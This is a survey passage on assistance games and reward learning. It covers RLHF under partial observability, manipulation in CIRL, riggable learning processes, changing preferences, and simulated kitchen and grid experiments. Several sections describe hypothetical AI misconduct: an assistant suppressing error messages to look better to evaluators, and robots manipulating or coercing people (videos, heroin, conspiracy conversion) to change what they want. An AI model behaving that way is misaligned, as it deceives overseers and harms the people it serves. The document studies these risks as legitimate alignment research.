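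Standard RLHF assumes that the human evaluator saw the full state, so it trains the assistant to maximise how good its behaviour looks to her. Suppose an assistant can suppress error messages while installing software. If she sees no error and does not suspect that one was hidden, she prefers that result to a visible failure, and the assistant learns to suppress error messages. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The opposite problem, overjustification, occurs when she is too suspicious. If she takes a lack of output in the log to mean that the assistant skipped a step, it learns to produce long logs that she would rather not read.

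Lang and colleagues prove that, when the state fully determines the observation, a policy that is optimal according to RLHF but not truly optimal must show at least one of these faults compared with a truly optimal policy that RLHF would not choose. The faults do not arise if the human knows the system's exact policy and reasons perfectly about it, but Lang and colleagues call that case unrealistic.

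In a partially observable assistance game (POAG) described by Emmons and colleagues, an installation succeeds half the time, and running an experiment afterwards earns 1 if the installation succeeded and −2 if it failed. Without a log, running the experiment would earn −0.5 on average, so the human does not run it and earns 0. If the robot turns logging on, she can see whether the installation succeeded, so she runs the experiment only after a success and earns 0.5 on average. An optimal robot would therefore turn logging on and reveal any installation errors.

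To learn correctly from the feedback of a human who sees only part of the state, the system needs to model both what she believes and how she chooses. Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated human in four settings. The standard learner found the best policy in none of them, while a learner given the human's beliefs found it in three.

Even a perfect model of her beliefs may not be enough to infer her rewards. Suppose two sequences produce the same log and she considers them equally likely whenever she sees it. Her feedback then depends only on the average of their rewards, so rewards of 5 and 5 fit it as well as 9 and 1. In general, any change to G that averages to zero under every belief she might form leaves her choices the same, provided some reward function could produce the changed G. This kind of ambiguity explains why the better-informed learner failed in one setting. It was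 also present in one of the three settings where that learner succeeded, and Lang and colleagues attribute that success to luck. They prove that where no ambiguity exists, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred rewards.

Nobody could write down a person's beliefs about every possible sequence of states, and people probably do not form such beliefs. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore replace the sequences with features that the person cares about. Her feedback on an observation o is

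Σ_f (how strongly she believes feature f is present, given o) · (how much she values f)

In an early experiment, for example, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. A learner that correctly modelled their belief that the hand had grasped the ball could attribute their approval to grasping.

This works only if her beliefs vary enough between observations. If she believes the hand is near the ball in exactly the videos where she believes it has grasped the ball, her feedback cannot show which of the two she values. But the model of her beliefs does not have to be exact. Lang and Forré prove that a different set of features can replace hers if a linear translation turns one set into the other in a way that is consistent with her beliefs about each observation, and if feedback under the substitute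 model leaves no ambiguity. They suggest building such a model from a large pretrained AI system, but have not tried it.

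## Humans who do not know the reward parameter or can be changed by the robot

The 2016 definition of CIRL assumes that the human knows the reward parameter θ and that θ stays the same throughout the game. But people discover some of their tastes by trying things, and advertisers, friends and machines can change what they want. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, constructed a game in which the robot can change what the human wants.

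### A robot that changes what the human pursues

Nothing is at stake in the first round of Armstrong's game. Every action earns zero, and none affects the next state. But one of the robot's actions is manipulative, such as a trick, a drug or effective propaganda. If the robot takes it, the human goes on to follow the optimal policy for a different reward parameter, θ′. Otherwise she follows the optimal policy for her own θ. If I is 1 when the robot has manipulated her and 0 when it has not, her policy is

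π = (1 − I) · π_θ + I · π_θ′

Suppose a person in the kitchen wants soup, and the robot can first show her a video about sandwiches. If it does, she makes a sandwich; otherwise she makes soup. Showing the video changes neither the counter nor the robot's belief about θ, because the robot's own action is no evidence about her. Her policy therefore depends on the history in a way that neither a state-and-parameter policy nor a belief-dependent policy can express.

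In general, no θ makes this policy optimal, because the reward in a CIRL game depends on the current state and actions, not on what the robot did earlier. Armstrong considers several ways for the robot to interpret the human's behavior.

The robot could treat the human as partly irrational and assume that she really wants soup but the video interferes with her judgement. To do so, it needs to know which of its actions have this effect, and a robot that could recognise all its manipulative actions would not have had this problem.

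The robot could instead treat whatever the human ends up pursuing as her reward. Suppose tomatoes are out of stock half the time, so the two players can finish soup only half the time but can always finish a sandwich. The robot then expects a reward of 0.5 without the video and 1 with it, so it shows the video.

The designer could also allow rewards that depend on the history. A single parameter can then fit her behaviour, with soup worth x if she has not seen the video and a sandwich worth y if she has. The robot learns about this parameter in the usual way, but it still shows the video whenever y is more than x/2. She behaves identically for all positive x and y, so whether the robot shows her the video depends on its prior over these numbers. She could use her first move to object, but only if she knows about the video beforehand and has an action that expresses the objection.

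### Why behaviour alone cannot separate wants from mistakes

A common proposal is to give the robot a prior b(θ) over human preferences and let it update by the rule b′(θ) ∝ π(a | s, θ) · b(θ). Armstrong argues that almost all the difficulty lies in the other factor, π(a | s, θ), which links preferences to behaviour. Someone who orders Sichuan hot pot, praises it and recommends the restaurant to friends probably likes hot pot, but the same behaviour is weak evidence about her tastes if she owes money to the mobster who owns the restaurant.

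The robot cannot learn this link from behaviour alone, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is a function that turns any reward function into a policy, and it contains all her rationality and all her biases. Suppose the robot already knows her policy π perfectly. It then has to find a planner and a reward function with

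p(R) = π

Every possible reward function is consistent with the human's policy π under some planner, because one planner produces π whatever the reward is. Watching the human in more situations does not help, because the robot can already predict everything she would do. Whatever policy the robot follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible.

Scientists usually deal with a surplus of explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair (p, R), and find that absurd explanations do very well:

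- She values nothing, and follows π regardless of her reward.
- She earns 1 whenever she does what π prescribes, and always maximises her immediate reward.
- She earns −1 whenever she does what π prescribes, and always minimises her immediate reward.

Each pair needs only a few extra lines of code once a program contains π. No explanation can be much shorter, because any pair that fits must contain enough information to produce π. A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it would have to specify, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last claim but do not prove it, and their results assume a "reasonable" programming language.

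Favouring simple explanations also doesn't distinguish a reward from its opposite. If a planner and a reward R fit the human's behaviour, then so does −R with a planner that treats every reward as its negative. Suppose a robot thinks she is equally likely to love or hate tomatoes, and gives a probability of 0.9 to her always choosing what she prefers and 0.1 to her always choosing the reverse. When she first picks tomatoes, its belief that she loves them rises to 0.9, and it stays there even if she picks them another thousand times.

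People constantly infer what others want, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which go beyond a preference for simple explanations and do not come from observation.

Rohin Shah and three colleagues ran into the same problem in a 2019 paper, when they trained a neural network to learn a simulated human's planner and reward together. Shah told the podcast host Daniel Filan that without further assumptions the learned reward was close to arbitrary, and optimising it earned about zero on average. One remedy they tried was to start the network from an optimal planner and adjust it to fit the behaviour, which assumes that people are nearly rational. Another was to train the planner first on tasks with a known true reward. Both remedies also assume that the same planner applies across tasks.

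### Can an optimal robot rig what it learns?

Armstrong's examples suggest that a robot might steer its own learning towards rewards that are easy to earn. Shah replied that a robot that plays a CIRL game optimally has no incentive to do this. By construction, the game has one true θ, which the robot does not know and cannot change. An optimal robot must therefore act like a Bayesian who is uncertain about θ, and a Bayesian cannot expect evidence to shift a belief in a chosen direction. In symbols,

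Σ_a P(a) · b′(θ | a) = b(θ)

where P(a) is the robot's probability that the human will take action a. In the tomato example, where she reaches for the tomatoes with probability 0.8 if she wants soup and 0.1 if she wants a sandwich, the robot's belief in soup rises from 1/2 to 8/9 if she does so, which has probability 0.45, and falls to 2/11 if she does not. The average is 0.45 · 8/9 + 0.55 · 2/11 = 1/2, exactly where it started.

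Now suppose that after the video she would reach for the tomatoes only 10 per cent of the time, whatever she wanted. A robot that knows this learns nothing from her choice, so its belief stays at 1/2.

Shah contrasted this with a two-part system, in which an estimator applies a fixed update rule and a controller maximises reward under the resulting estimate. If the estimator keeps using 0.8 and 0.1 after the video, its average belief in soup drops to about 0.25. If sandwiches are easier to make, the controller can then increase its estimated reward by showing the video. In an assistance game, the robot maximises expected reward under the prior and has no separate estimator to manipulate.

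Shah accepted that an assistance game can still go badly wrong. Suppose a designer computes an optimal policy for a game with a Boltzmann-rational human, then deploys it among real people. The robot might give someone heroin to find out whether she likes it, see her ask for more, and wrongly conclude that she does because its model of her is false. It would not have given her the heroin to make her ask for more and so make its own task easier. Within one game, θ cannot change from not wanting heroin to wanting it. If real people do change in this way, the policy is no longer optimal with them, and its behaviour depends on how it generalises.

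In a rejoinder, Armstrong argued that Bayesian updating does not prevent the behaviour people worry about. Suppose the robot can predict that a person would refuse heroin now, but would ask for more if someone forced a first dose on her. If it assumes that she knows her reward and acts rationally, it needs a reward that explains both responses, such as one in which heroin is bad for her before the first dose and good for her afterwards. If the benefit afterwards is large enough, the optimal policy is to force the first dose on her. This involves no deception between parts of the robot, because the estimator and the controller have the same information. The robot can reach this conclusion from its prediction alone, without having given anyone heroin.

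The designer cannot simply exclude rewards that depend on circumstances, because ordinary preferences also depend on them. People want food when they are hungry but not when they are full. A patient may want an operation only if she has agreed to it, so a robot that expects the operation to help her has a reason to talk her into it. Armstrong would let a robot persuade someone to try strawberries she will come to love, but not force heroin on her. To tell the two cases apart, the robot needs human judgements about which kinds of influence are acceptable.

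In a CIRL game, a person can tell the robot not to give her heroin. Armstrong agreed that this makes CIRL slightly safer than ordinary IRL, but expected the advantage to disappear once the robot could predict when she would object.

Armstrong later acknowledged that he had misread Shah, whose claim was only about rigging relative to a given game and its prior. Shah agreed that inferring rewards by assuming that people are rational would probably be unsafe, and that assistance games do not come close to handling people who acquire new preferences.

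*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) formally defines two properties of learning processes that help to clarify the disagreement. A learning process is uninfluenceable if the reward depends only on facts about the environment that the agent cannot change. It is unriggable if the average of the reward functions the agent might end up with, weighted by probability, is the same whatever policy the agent follows.

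Their main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer as final. Banking is easier to succeed in, so it gives a reward of 10, compared with 1 for medicine. If the parents always agree, asking only reveals a fact, so the process is uninfluenceable. If the mother is certain to say banker and the father doctor, the child can choose the answer by choosing whom to ask, so the process is riggable. If each parent's answer is an independent coin flip, the process is unriggable, because each career has a one-half chance whichever parent the child asks. It is still influenceable, because the choice of parent can change the answer.

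A process of this last kind can go wrong. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns a reward if its own side wins. Before the flip, the agent can arrange to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. The chance that it will be rewarded if white wins is one half either way, so this change is not rigging. The agent still has a reason to make the change, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

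A constant average belief therefore does not rule out manipulation. Shah's argument holds because θ is fixed in a CIRL game, so learning about it is uninfluenceable, and Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. But this does not protect a person if the model is wrong about what they want. Armstrong shows that a wrong model can make coercion optimal, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result means that no amount of observed behaviour can confirm the link a model assumes between wants and actions.

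### A human who is still learning what she likes

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, drop the assumption that the human knows θ. A multi-armed bandit is a standard model of learning by trial and error, named after slot machines. A player repeatedly chooses one of N arms, each of which pays out at random with its own unknown average. In the assistive version, a round goes as follows:

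1. The human suggests an arm.
2. The robot sees the suggestion and pulls that arm or another one.
3. The human sees which arm the robot pulled and what it paid. The robot does not see the payment.

The human's policy has the form

π(hₜ | a₁, r₁, …, aₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁)

where hₜ is her suggestion in round t, and the a's and r's are the arms pulled and rewards received so far. θ is missing because she does not know it. The robot has to keep track of two things, what the arms are worth and what she has learned about them.

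Chan and colleagues measure regret, the reward lost compared with always pulling the best arm. If the human already knew the best arm and only slipped occasionally, the robot could pull the arm she had suggested most often, and the expected total regret would stay bounded. When she is still learning, the pair can do no better than a single player who sees every reward, and that player's regret grows at least logarithmically with the number of rounds.

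The robot can still help if the human suggests the arm with the highest average reward so far more often than any other. The robot keeps trying every arm, but less and less often, and otherwise pulls the arm she has suggested most often. The extra trials make her averages accurate, and the average regret per round shrinks to zero.

Without those trials, the human and robot can get stuck on the worse arm. Suppose a familiar arm yields 0.5 per round on average and an unfamiliar one 0.8. If the first tries of the unfamiliar arm go badly, a human who always suggests the best arm so far returns to the familiar one. A robot that assumes she already knows what she wants follows the majority of her suggestions. Neither tries the better arm again, and they lose an average of 0.3 in every later round.

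A human who learns badly can be easy to help. Under the rule "win-stay-lose-shift", she suggests the same arm again if it gave a reward and a different one if it did not. If she follows this rule alone, she chooses a worse arm in a fixed fraction of rounds. But when each reward is either 1 or 0, the robot can tell exactly what she received from her next suggestion, so it can do as well as the best possible player who sees the rewards.

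More generally, her suggestions have to carry enough information. If the robot picks a wrong arm with probability at most f, the suggestions must contain at least

(1 − f) · log₂ N − 1

bits of information about which arm is best. With 1,024 arms and an error rate of 10 per cent, that is 8 bits.

Chan and colleagues tested these results with simulated humans, four arms and 50 rounds. They trained a separate robot for each of six models of the human, then paired each robot with every kind of human. The numbers below are changes in total reward compared with no robot:

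| How the human chooses | Robot has the right model | Robot assumes she usually picks the best arm so far | Robot assumes she knows the best arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually the best arm so far | +2.13 | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | +0.94 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | +0.33 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit | +2.43 | +1.76 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index | −0.71 | −1.09 | −1.50 |

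Thompson sampling picks each arm with the probability that it is the best one, given the results so far. The upper-credible-limit rule, which researchers have used as a model of people, favours arms that might turn out well. The Gittins index is close to optimal, so the robot could improve on it very little. Chan and colleagues attributed the small loss to their approximate training method.

A robot that assumed the human already knew the best arm made things worse for four of the five learners. Assuming that she usually picks the arm with the best results so far was much safer, and helped all four suboptimal learners. When the robot had the right model of her, the win-stay-lose-shift human had an average regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best player without help. Across 12 strategies, regret with a robot's help tended to be lower when the human's early suggestions carried more information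 about the best arm (correlation −0.82).

These humans followed simple rules, and the bandit has no world state that changes from round to round. Chan and colleagues did not test the robots with people.

### Learning a person's biases while helping her

The human in De Peuter and Kaski (2022), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, knows her reward but cannot describe it, and has biases of which she is unaware. The assistant gives advice and she decides what to do. It keeps a joint belief about her reward parameters θ and her bias parameters φ:

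b′(θ, φ) ∝ π(a | s, d, θ, φ) · b(θ, φ)

where d is the advice and a is what she does after hearing it. In their model, she first picks an action of her own by a Boltzmann rule. She then switches to the recommended action with a probability that depends on how much better it looks to her. If she rejects good advice, the assistant has to work out whether it has misjudged her tastes or run into a bias.

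In one simulation, a person plans a day trip from 100 possible sights. About half the simulated people had an anchoring bias that stopped them from considering additions more than 500 metres from their current route. From 18 interactions onwards, advising the person produced significantly better trips than every method in which a machine learned the reward and then took over. After 11 interactions, an assistant that inferred whether the person had the bias also did better than assistants that assumed everyone or nobody had it.

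In another simulation, a person manages stocks of three products and systematically overestimates or underestimates demand. Over 50 steps, she earned 123.7 on average without help and 185.5 with advice. An automated system that knew her true reward earned 187.6. The best system that first watched her and then took over earned 165.6.

Armstrong and Mindermann's result does not rule this out, because De Peuter and Kaski supply the missing assumptions. Their assistant is given the possible biases and how each one affects behaviour. The simulated people follow the assistant's model of them, and De Peuter and Kaski did not test what happens when that model is wrong. They expect advice to limit the damage, since a person can ignore bad suggestions, but warn that an assistant with an accurate model of someone's biases could exploit them.

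The assistance game in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) similarly gives the human a hidden type that covers both her tastes and how rational she is. The robot infers the type from a set of her choices. The players share knowledge of the game's parameters, so here too the robot starts out knowing which kinds of irrationality are possible.

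### When the reward parameter changes

Work from 2026 has relaxed the assumption of a fixed θ only in part. In the game that Lazarski and Fisac study, the human still knows her objective from the start. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let θ change between rounds, but not in response to play. Against an adversary who does respond to play, the loss of a sixth of a point per round in their example with two human actions is one case of a general lower bound, which they prove for some games with m human actions and more than m preferences:

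(m − 1) / (2m + 2)

With nine actions, the players lose at least 0.4 per round, even if the players know in advance which preferences the adversary will use. This bound does not apply directly to a robot that changes its user's tastes, because such a robot is not an adversary of this kind. The guarantees for preferences fixed in advance do not apply directly either.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model the robot's influence explicitly. In their dynamic-reward MDP, θ changes along with the world:

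T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

Here a is the AI system's action, and θ is the person's whole state of mind, including beliefs and emotions. The person takes no actions in this model, so there is no human policy to misspecify. The difficulty is that what the person wants the system to do can vary with θ.

Their main example is Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob originally values each exposure to conspiracy theories at −100, but after the change he values it at +100. If the system scores each step by Bob's values at that step, it loses 100 at the first exposure and gains 100 at every later one. Converting him is therefore optimal when the horizon is three or more steps.

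A CIRL game with a fixed θ evaluates everything by the person's initial reward. This protects Bob if he starts with his original preferences, but if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps him one, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind. Using the initial reward can also push people away from their initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet although he would hate the life. A system that serves his initial ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, even though he later judges that life to be worth −10 per step.

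Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives. Evaluating outcomes by the person's final reward further increases the system's incentive to manipulate, and in Bob's case converting him is optimal even with a horizon of one step. Shortening the horizon removes some incentives but creates others. For example, a recommender system that plans only one step ahead will choose clickbait, while one that plans further ahead can account for the resulting loss of the user's trust.

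The most cautious of these objectives allows a policy only if, under every reward function the person could come to have, it does at least as well as the system doing nothing. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets this condition.

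## What computed solutions and simulated humans do

When the human knows θ and θ never changes, a computer can solve a small assistance game exactly or approximately and show what each player does. Researchers published the first such solutions between 2016 and 2019, for toy problems set on grids and in kitchens. The human in these games is usually a formula or a trained program.

### Steering a robot around a grid

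Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran the earliest of these experiments in 2016. A robot starts in the middle of a grid. For the first half of the game, the human steers it by remote control. The robot then starts again from a random square and steers itself. There are either 3 or 10 landmarks, whose positions both players know, and the reward at a square is

R(s; θ) = φ(s) · θ

where φ(s) lists how close the square is to each landmark and θ gives each landmark a weight between −1 and 1. Only the human knows the weights.

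The robot is literal. It uses maximum-entropy IRL, which assumes that people choose routes at random but favour those with higher rewards. It looks for weights that would produce, on average, the same feature totals as the route it observed. A human who knows this can choose the route τ that maximises

φ(τ) · θ − η · ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) is the sum of the features along the route, and φ_θ is the sum the robot would expect from someone with her weights. The first term is the reward she earns along the route, and the second penalises routes that would mislead the robot about her weights. The number η sets how much reward she will give up to be informative.

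Suppose the human has ten steps, and each step beside one landmark is worth 1 and beside the other 0.8. Staying at the better landmark earns 10, while spending six steps there and four at the other earns 9.2. If the robot would expect this split from someone with her weights, staying at the better landmark carries a penalty of η · (4² + 4²) = 32η. She therefore visits both landmarks whenever η is above 0.025.

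The rule only approximates her best response. Ideally, the penalty would measure how much reward the robot later loses because its estimate is wrong, but computing that for many routes takes too long, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used the squared distance.

In one illustration, the literal human goes straight to the area with the highest reward and stays there. The robot learns where that area is and little else. The instructive human visits both areas with high rewards, and the robot's estimate of the reward map is much more accurate.

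Hadfield-Menell and colleagues repeated the comparison with 500 randomly drawn sets of weights. They measured the reward the robot lost by not knowing θ and, in two ways, how far its estimate of θ was from the truth. The instructive human did better on all three measures, with both 3 and 10 landmarks (p < 0.0001). On the two measures of the estimate, her advantage was larger with 3 landmarks, which suggests that more parameters are harder to teach. The tiny p-value is less impressive than it looks, because researchers can always draw more cases in a simulation.

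The experiment also varied how rational the robot expected the human to be. The instructive human taught best when the robot expected moderate noise in her behaviour. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from any route. If the robot expects perfect behaviour, she cannot show it which weights are hers, because many sets of weights share the same best route. The inference ceiling in the block-building game has the same cause.

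### Finding the human's choice inside the planner

The instructive human responds to a robot whose way of learning is already fixed. Computing both policies together is harder, because the coordinator in the POMDP reduction has to consider every decision rule the human might follow. In 2018, Malik and colleagues showed that a planner can avoid this by calculating how a human who knows θ would respond to a given plan for the robot.

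Their method changes the Bellman update, the step in dynamic programming that computes the value of acting now from values one round later. It works as follows:

1. The planner starts at the last round and works backwards. It considers each robot plan σ, with its first action aᴿ and its follow-up plan v(aᴴ) for each human action aᴴ.
2. For each follow-up plan, the planner has already computed the value α(s; θ) in every state and for every reward parameter.
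3. The human's Q-value for an action is the expected value of the follow-up plan that it triggers:

   Q(s, aᴴ, σ; θ) = Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) · α_v(aᴴ)(s′; θ)

4. A rational human takes the action with the highest Q-value, so the value of the whole plan is

   α_σ(s; θ) = R(s; θ) + γ · max Q(s, aᴴ, σ; θ)

   where the maximum is over her actions.
5. The planner discards plans that are not the best for any belief and moves back one round. At the start of the game, the robot picks the plan with the highest value averaged over its belief.

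For example, suppose the sandwich or the soup has to be ready in two rounds, with exactly the ingredients in the recipe. The robot plans to prepare meat now and to choose its second action by what the human does in the meantime. The human's Q-values, leaving the discount aside, are:

| Her first action | Robot's second action | Q-value if she wants soup | Q-value if she wants a sandwich |
|---|---|---|---|
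| Tomatoes | Bread | 1 | 0 |
| Bread | Tomatoes | 1 | 0 |
| Meat | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing | Bread | 0 | 1 |

If she wants a sandwich, she should do nothing in the first round. If she wants soup, she can start with tomatoes or bread. The planner gets this from the table without examining all 16 decision rules.

The same step works for a human who makes mistakes. The planner replaces the maximum by an average over her actions, weighted by their probabilities:

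α_σ(s; θ) = R(s; θ) + γ · Σ π(aᴴ | Q) · Q(s, aᴴ, σ; θ)

The human's policy π can be any function of her Q-values, such as the Boltzmann rule. If she wants a sandwich and the robot follows the plan in the table, they succeed about 96 per cent of the time at β = 5 but only 17 per cent at β = 1, because she has to choose correctly in both rounds.

Malik and colleagues proved that the method finds an optimal pair of policies when the human is perfectly rational. The proof relies on the maximum in step 4 and does not apply to a noisy human. At β = 5, a noisy human choosing between options worth 1 and 0 earns 0.993 on average. Raising the worse option to 0.5 lowers her average to 0.962 because she picks it more often. The best plan for a noisy human may therefore include a follow-up that does badly after a mistake, and the planner may already have discarded that follow-up.

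A human who chooses by her Q-values changes her behaviour when the robot's plan changes, unlike one whose policy depends only on the state and the parameter. Suppose the robot instead plans to do nothing after she prepares bread and to prepare tomatoes after she does nothing. If she wants a sandwich, she should now start with bread, although the counter and the recipe are the same as before. Since the robot picks its plan based on its belief, her actions also depend on that belief.

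### How much faster the method is

With two ingredients, each player has three actions, and the robot has 3⁴ = 81 possible plans for two rounds. This number stays the same however many recipes there are. The coordinator also chooses a decision rule in each round, which gives it about 530,000 two-round plans with two recipes, 43 million with three and 3.5 billion with four. The time that Malik and colleagues needed to solve the game exactly shows a similar pattern:

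| Recipes | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | Out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 5 | Out of memory | 0.22 seconds |
| 6 | Out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

Extra ingredients slow both methods down more than extra recipes do. With three ingredients, the standard solver had not finished after two hours, while the modified one took five seconds. The modified method's plans must still include a follow-up action for every action the human might take, so with seven ingredients the robot would have about 134 million two-round plans.

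For larger kitchens, Malik and colleagues built the same step into two approximate solvers. One plans only for a sample of the beliefs the robot might hold. In an hour, the standard version of this solver found nothing of value with five ingredients, while the modified version reached the highest possible value with five, six and seven. The other searches through simulated games and estimates the human's Q-values as it goes. With four ingredients and four recipes, it reached an average value of 0.63 after 30,000 simulated games, compared with 0.43 for the standard version.

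In another game, a scientist and a Mars rover take turns steering the rover towards rocks whose scientific value only the scientist knows. On a five-by-five grid with four rocks, the modified solver found a solution within two hours when each player could move two squares per turn, while the standard solver ran out of memory.

Lazarski and Fisac noted in 2026 that planning over beliefs is still too slow for a robot to do while it works with someone. In 2025, Laidlaw and colleagues used a neural network to handle a much larger game. The network learns to predict the reward parameters and the human's next action.

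### Doing nothing as a signal

Malik and colleagues describe a solution for the two-recipe kitchen that matches the plan in the table. The robot starts with meat, which both recipes need. A person who wants soup prepares tomatoes, and one who wants a sandwich waits.

Someone cooking alone would never wait, because waiting wastes a round. But a person and a robot together can prepare four units of ingredients in two rounds. Soup takes all four, while a sandwich takes only three. If the person waits in the first round, the sandwich is the only meal they can still finish in time, so a person who wants soup has no reason to wait. Starting with bread is more ambiguous, because both meals are still possible afterward.

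Following the rule "bread for a sandwich, tomatoes for soup" finishes either meal as quickly as signaling by waiting does. A person who had this rule in mind would not know that she was supposed to wait.

Malik and colleagues compared this solution with the one that IRL produces. There, a literal human picks her first ingredient at random from those in her recipe. If the robot sees her prepare bread, it puts the probability of a sandwich at

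(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 60 per cent

The robot then guesses that the human wants the sandwich, and if she wanted soup, the pair cannot finish it in the second round. In games with three ingredients and varying numbers of recipes, the optimal pair always made the right meal, while the literal pair failed up to half the time.

Fisac and colleagues found a similar signal in 2017. In their ChefWorld kitchen, soup needs puréed tomatoes and toasted bread, while salad needs chopped tomatoes, chopped spinach and toasted bread. Both players can chop and slice, but only the robot can purée and toast. In one scenario, the person wants soup but the robot initially believes she wants salad, and she signals her goal by waiting on her second turn.

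When the human pauses, a pragmatic robot reasons that she would have added spinach to make her goal clear if she wanted salad, so it switches to soup. A literal robot assumes that she acts as if it already knew the recipe, so it fails to infer from the same actions that she wants soup.

Fisac and colleagues look for a pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium, which avoids an endless regress in which the human reasons about the robot's belief, the robot reasons about her belief about its belief, and so on. They compute the equilibrium by dividing the range of possible beliefs into a finite grid, and they assume a Boltzmann-rational human. Malik and colleagues' method allows other policies based on Q-values and scales to larger games.

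### Teaching and noise

Fisac and colleagues computed how often the players would cook the right meal when there were four recipes and the robot initially considered them equally likely:

| Human's rationality | Literal human and literal robot | Pedagogic human and pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

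Teaching helps most when the human is fairly reliable. At β = 1, even the better pair barely outperforms two competent cooks who always make the same meal, which would be the right one a quarter of the time. At β = 2.5, a noisy teacher with a pragmatic robot does about as well as a flawless literal human with a literal robot.

Both players change between the columns, so these figures do not show how much of the gain comes from the human's teaching and how much from the robot's interpretation. Malik and colleagues separated the two in a kitchen with three ingredients and four recipes. They prepared robots for four kinds of human and paired each robot with all four. "Noisy" here means Boltzmann-rational. The teams made the right meal in the following share of games:

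| Actual human | Robot expects a rational teacher | Robot expects a noisy teacher | Robot expects a rational literal human | Robot expects a noisy literal human | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic, rational | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 94% |
| Pedagogic, noisy | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% | 91% |
| Literal, rational | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% | 70% |
| Literal, noisy | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% | 41% |

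The human's behaviour made by far the largest difference to the success rate. Teams with a teacher succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on average, even when the teacher was noisy. Teams with a literal human succeeded about 70 per cent of the time if the human was rational and about 40 per cent if the human was noisy.

The robot's assumption mattered less in the kitchen. A robot that expected a rational literal human did just as well with a teacher as the robots that expected a teacher, apparently because the teacher's signals were clear enough for a literal robot to understand. In the block-building game, however, a literal robot can make a teacher's efforts useless.

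The exception was the robot that expected a noisy literal human. It failed in a quarter of its games even with a perfect teacher, probably because it treated some of her signals as mistakes. It worked better than any other robot with the human it expected, but that team still failed more often than it succeeded.

In a follow-up, Malik and colleagues increased the number of simulated humans to 20. Some were Boltzmann-rational, while others usually chose the best action but acted at random 1 or 10 per cent of the time. Half also had a bias towards waiting, worth 0.25 per wait, which could make it unclear when waiting was a signal. Teams with a teacher again did much better, and mistakes and biases harmed them less.

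### Signals that two programs learn together

In these kitchens, the experimenters specified how the human chooses. Another approach is to train both players together and see what signals develop. Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) did this in *Training an Interactive Helper*, using two neural networks in a row of five cells. Objects of two kinds appear one at a time at the ends of the row. Collecting a good object adds 1 to the reward and collecting a bad one subtracts 1, but only one player, which stands in for the human, knows which kind is good. Each move by that player subtracts 0.1.

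After training, the informed player collects the first object if it is good and stays still if it is bad. Either way, the helper works out which kind is good and collects those objects from then on. The informed player makes about 4 moves per game, compared with 29 when it plays alone, and the reward rises from 6.0 to 9.3 out of 10. Doing nothing has become a signal, as in the kitchen, although nobody programmed either player to teach.

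The trained pair is not quite optimal. A single step towards a good object would have been enough to identify it, but Woodward and colleagues had not yet got the players to learn this shorter signal.

The same researchers extended the approach to a five-by-five grid in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019). When each of the informed player's moves carried a penalty of 0.4, the pair earned 3.6 per game, compared with 1.2 for the informed player alone and 4.0 when the assistant knew the goal from the start. With an assistant that had no memory, the pair earned only 2.0, because the assistant could not use what the informed player had done earlier.

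In another version, each player sees only the neighbouring squares, and the assistant already knows the goal in half the games, so the informed player has little reason to volunteer information. The assistant learns to ask by moving into the other player's view. The informed player then steps closer to the object if the assistant should collect it, and otherwise stays still.

Some of the habits that players learn are arbitrary. In one experiment, players nearly always made the same first move within a training run, but the direction of that move differed between runs. Players from different runs were less compatible because they had learned different conventions.

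### From simulated humans to people

The high success rates in the kitchens depend on a close match between the robot and the simulated human. The robot's planner usually contains the formula that generates the human's actions, including the right β, and the human calculates her Q-values from the robot's actual plan. A real person cannot see that plan. The mismatched teams that Malik and colleagues tested are a harder test, but the humans in them still choose by calculated values, sometimes with added randomness or a preference for waiting. The simulations do not include humans who forget the recipe or think that a pause means the robot should take over. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that success in simulation does not guarantee success with imperfect people, so they ran a small pilot study with volunteers.

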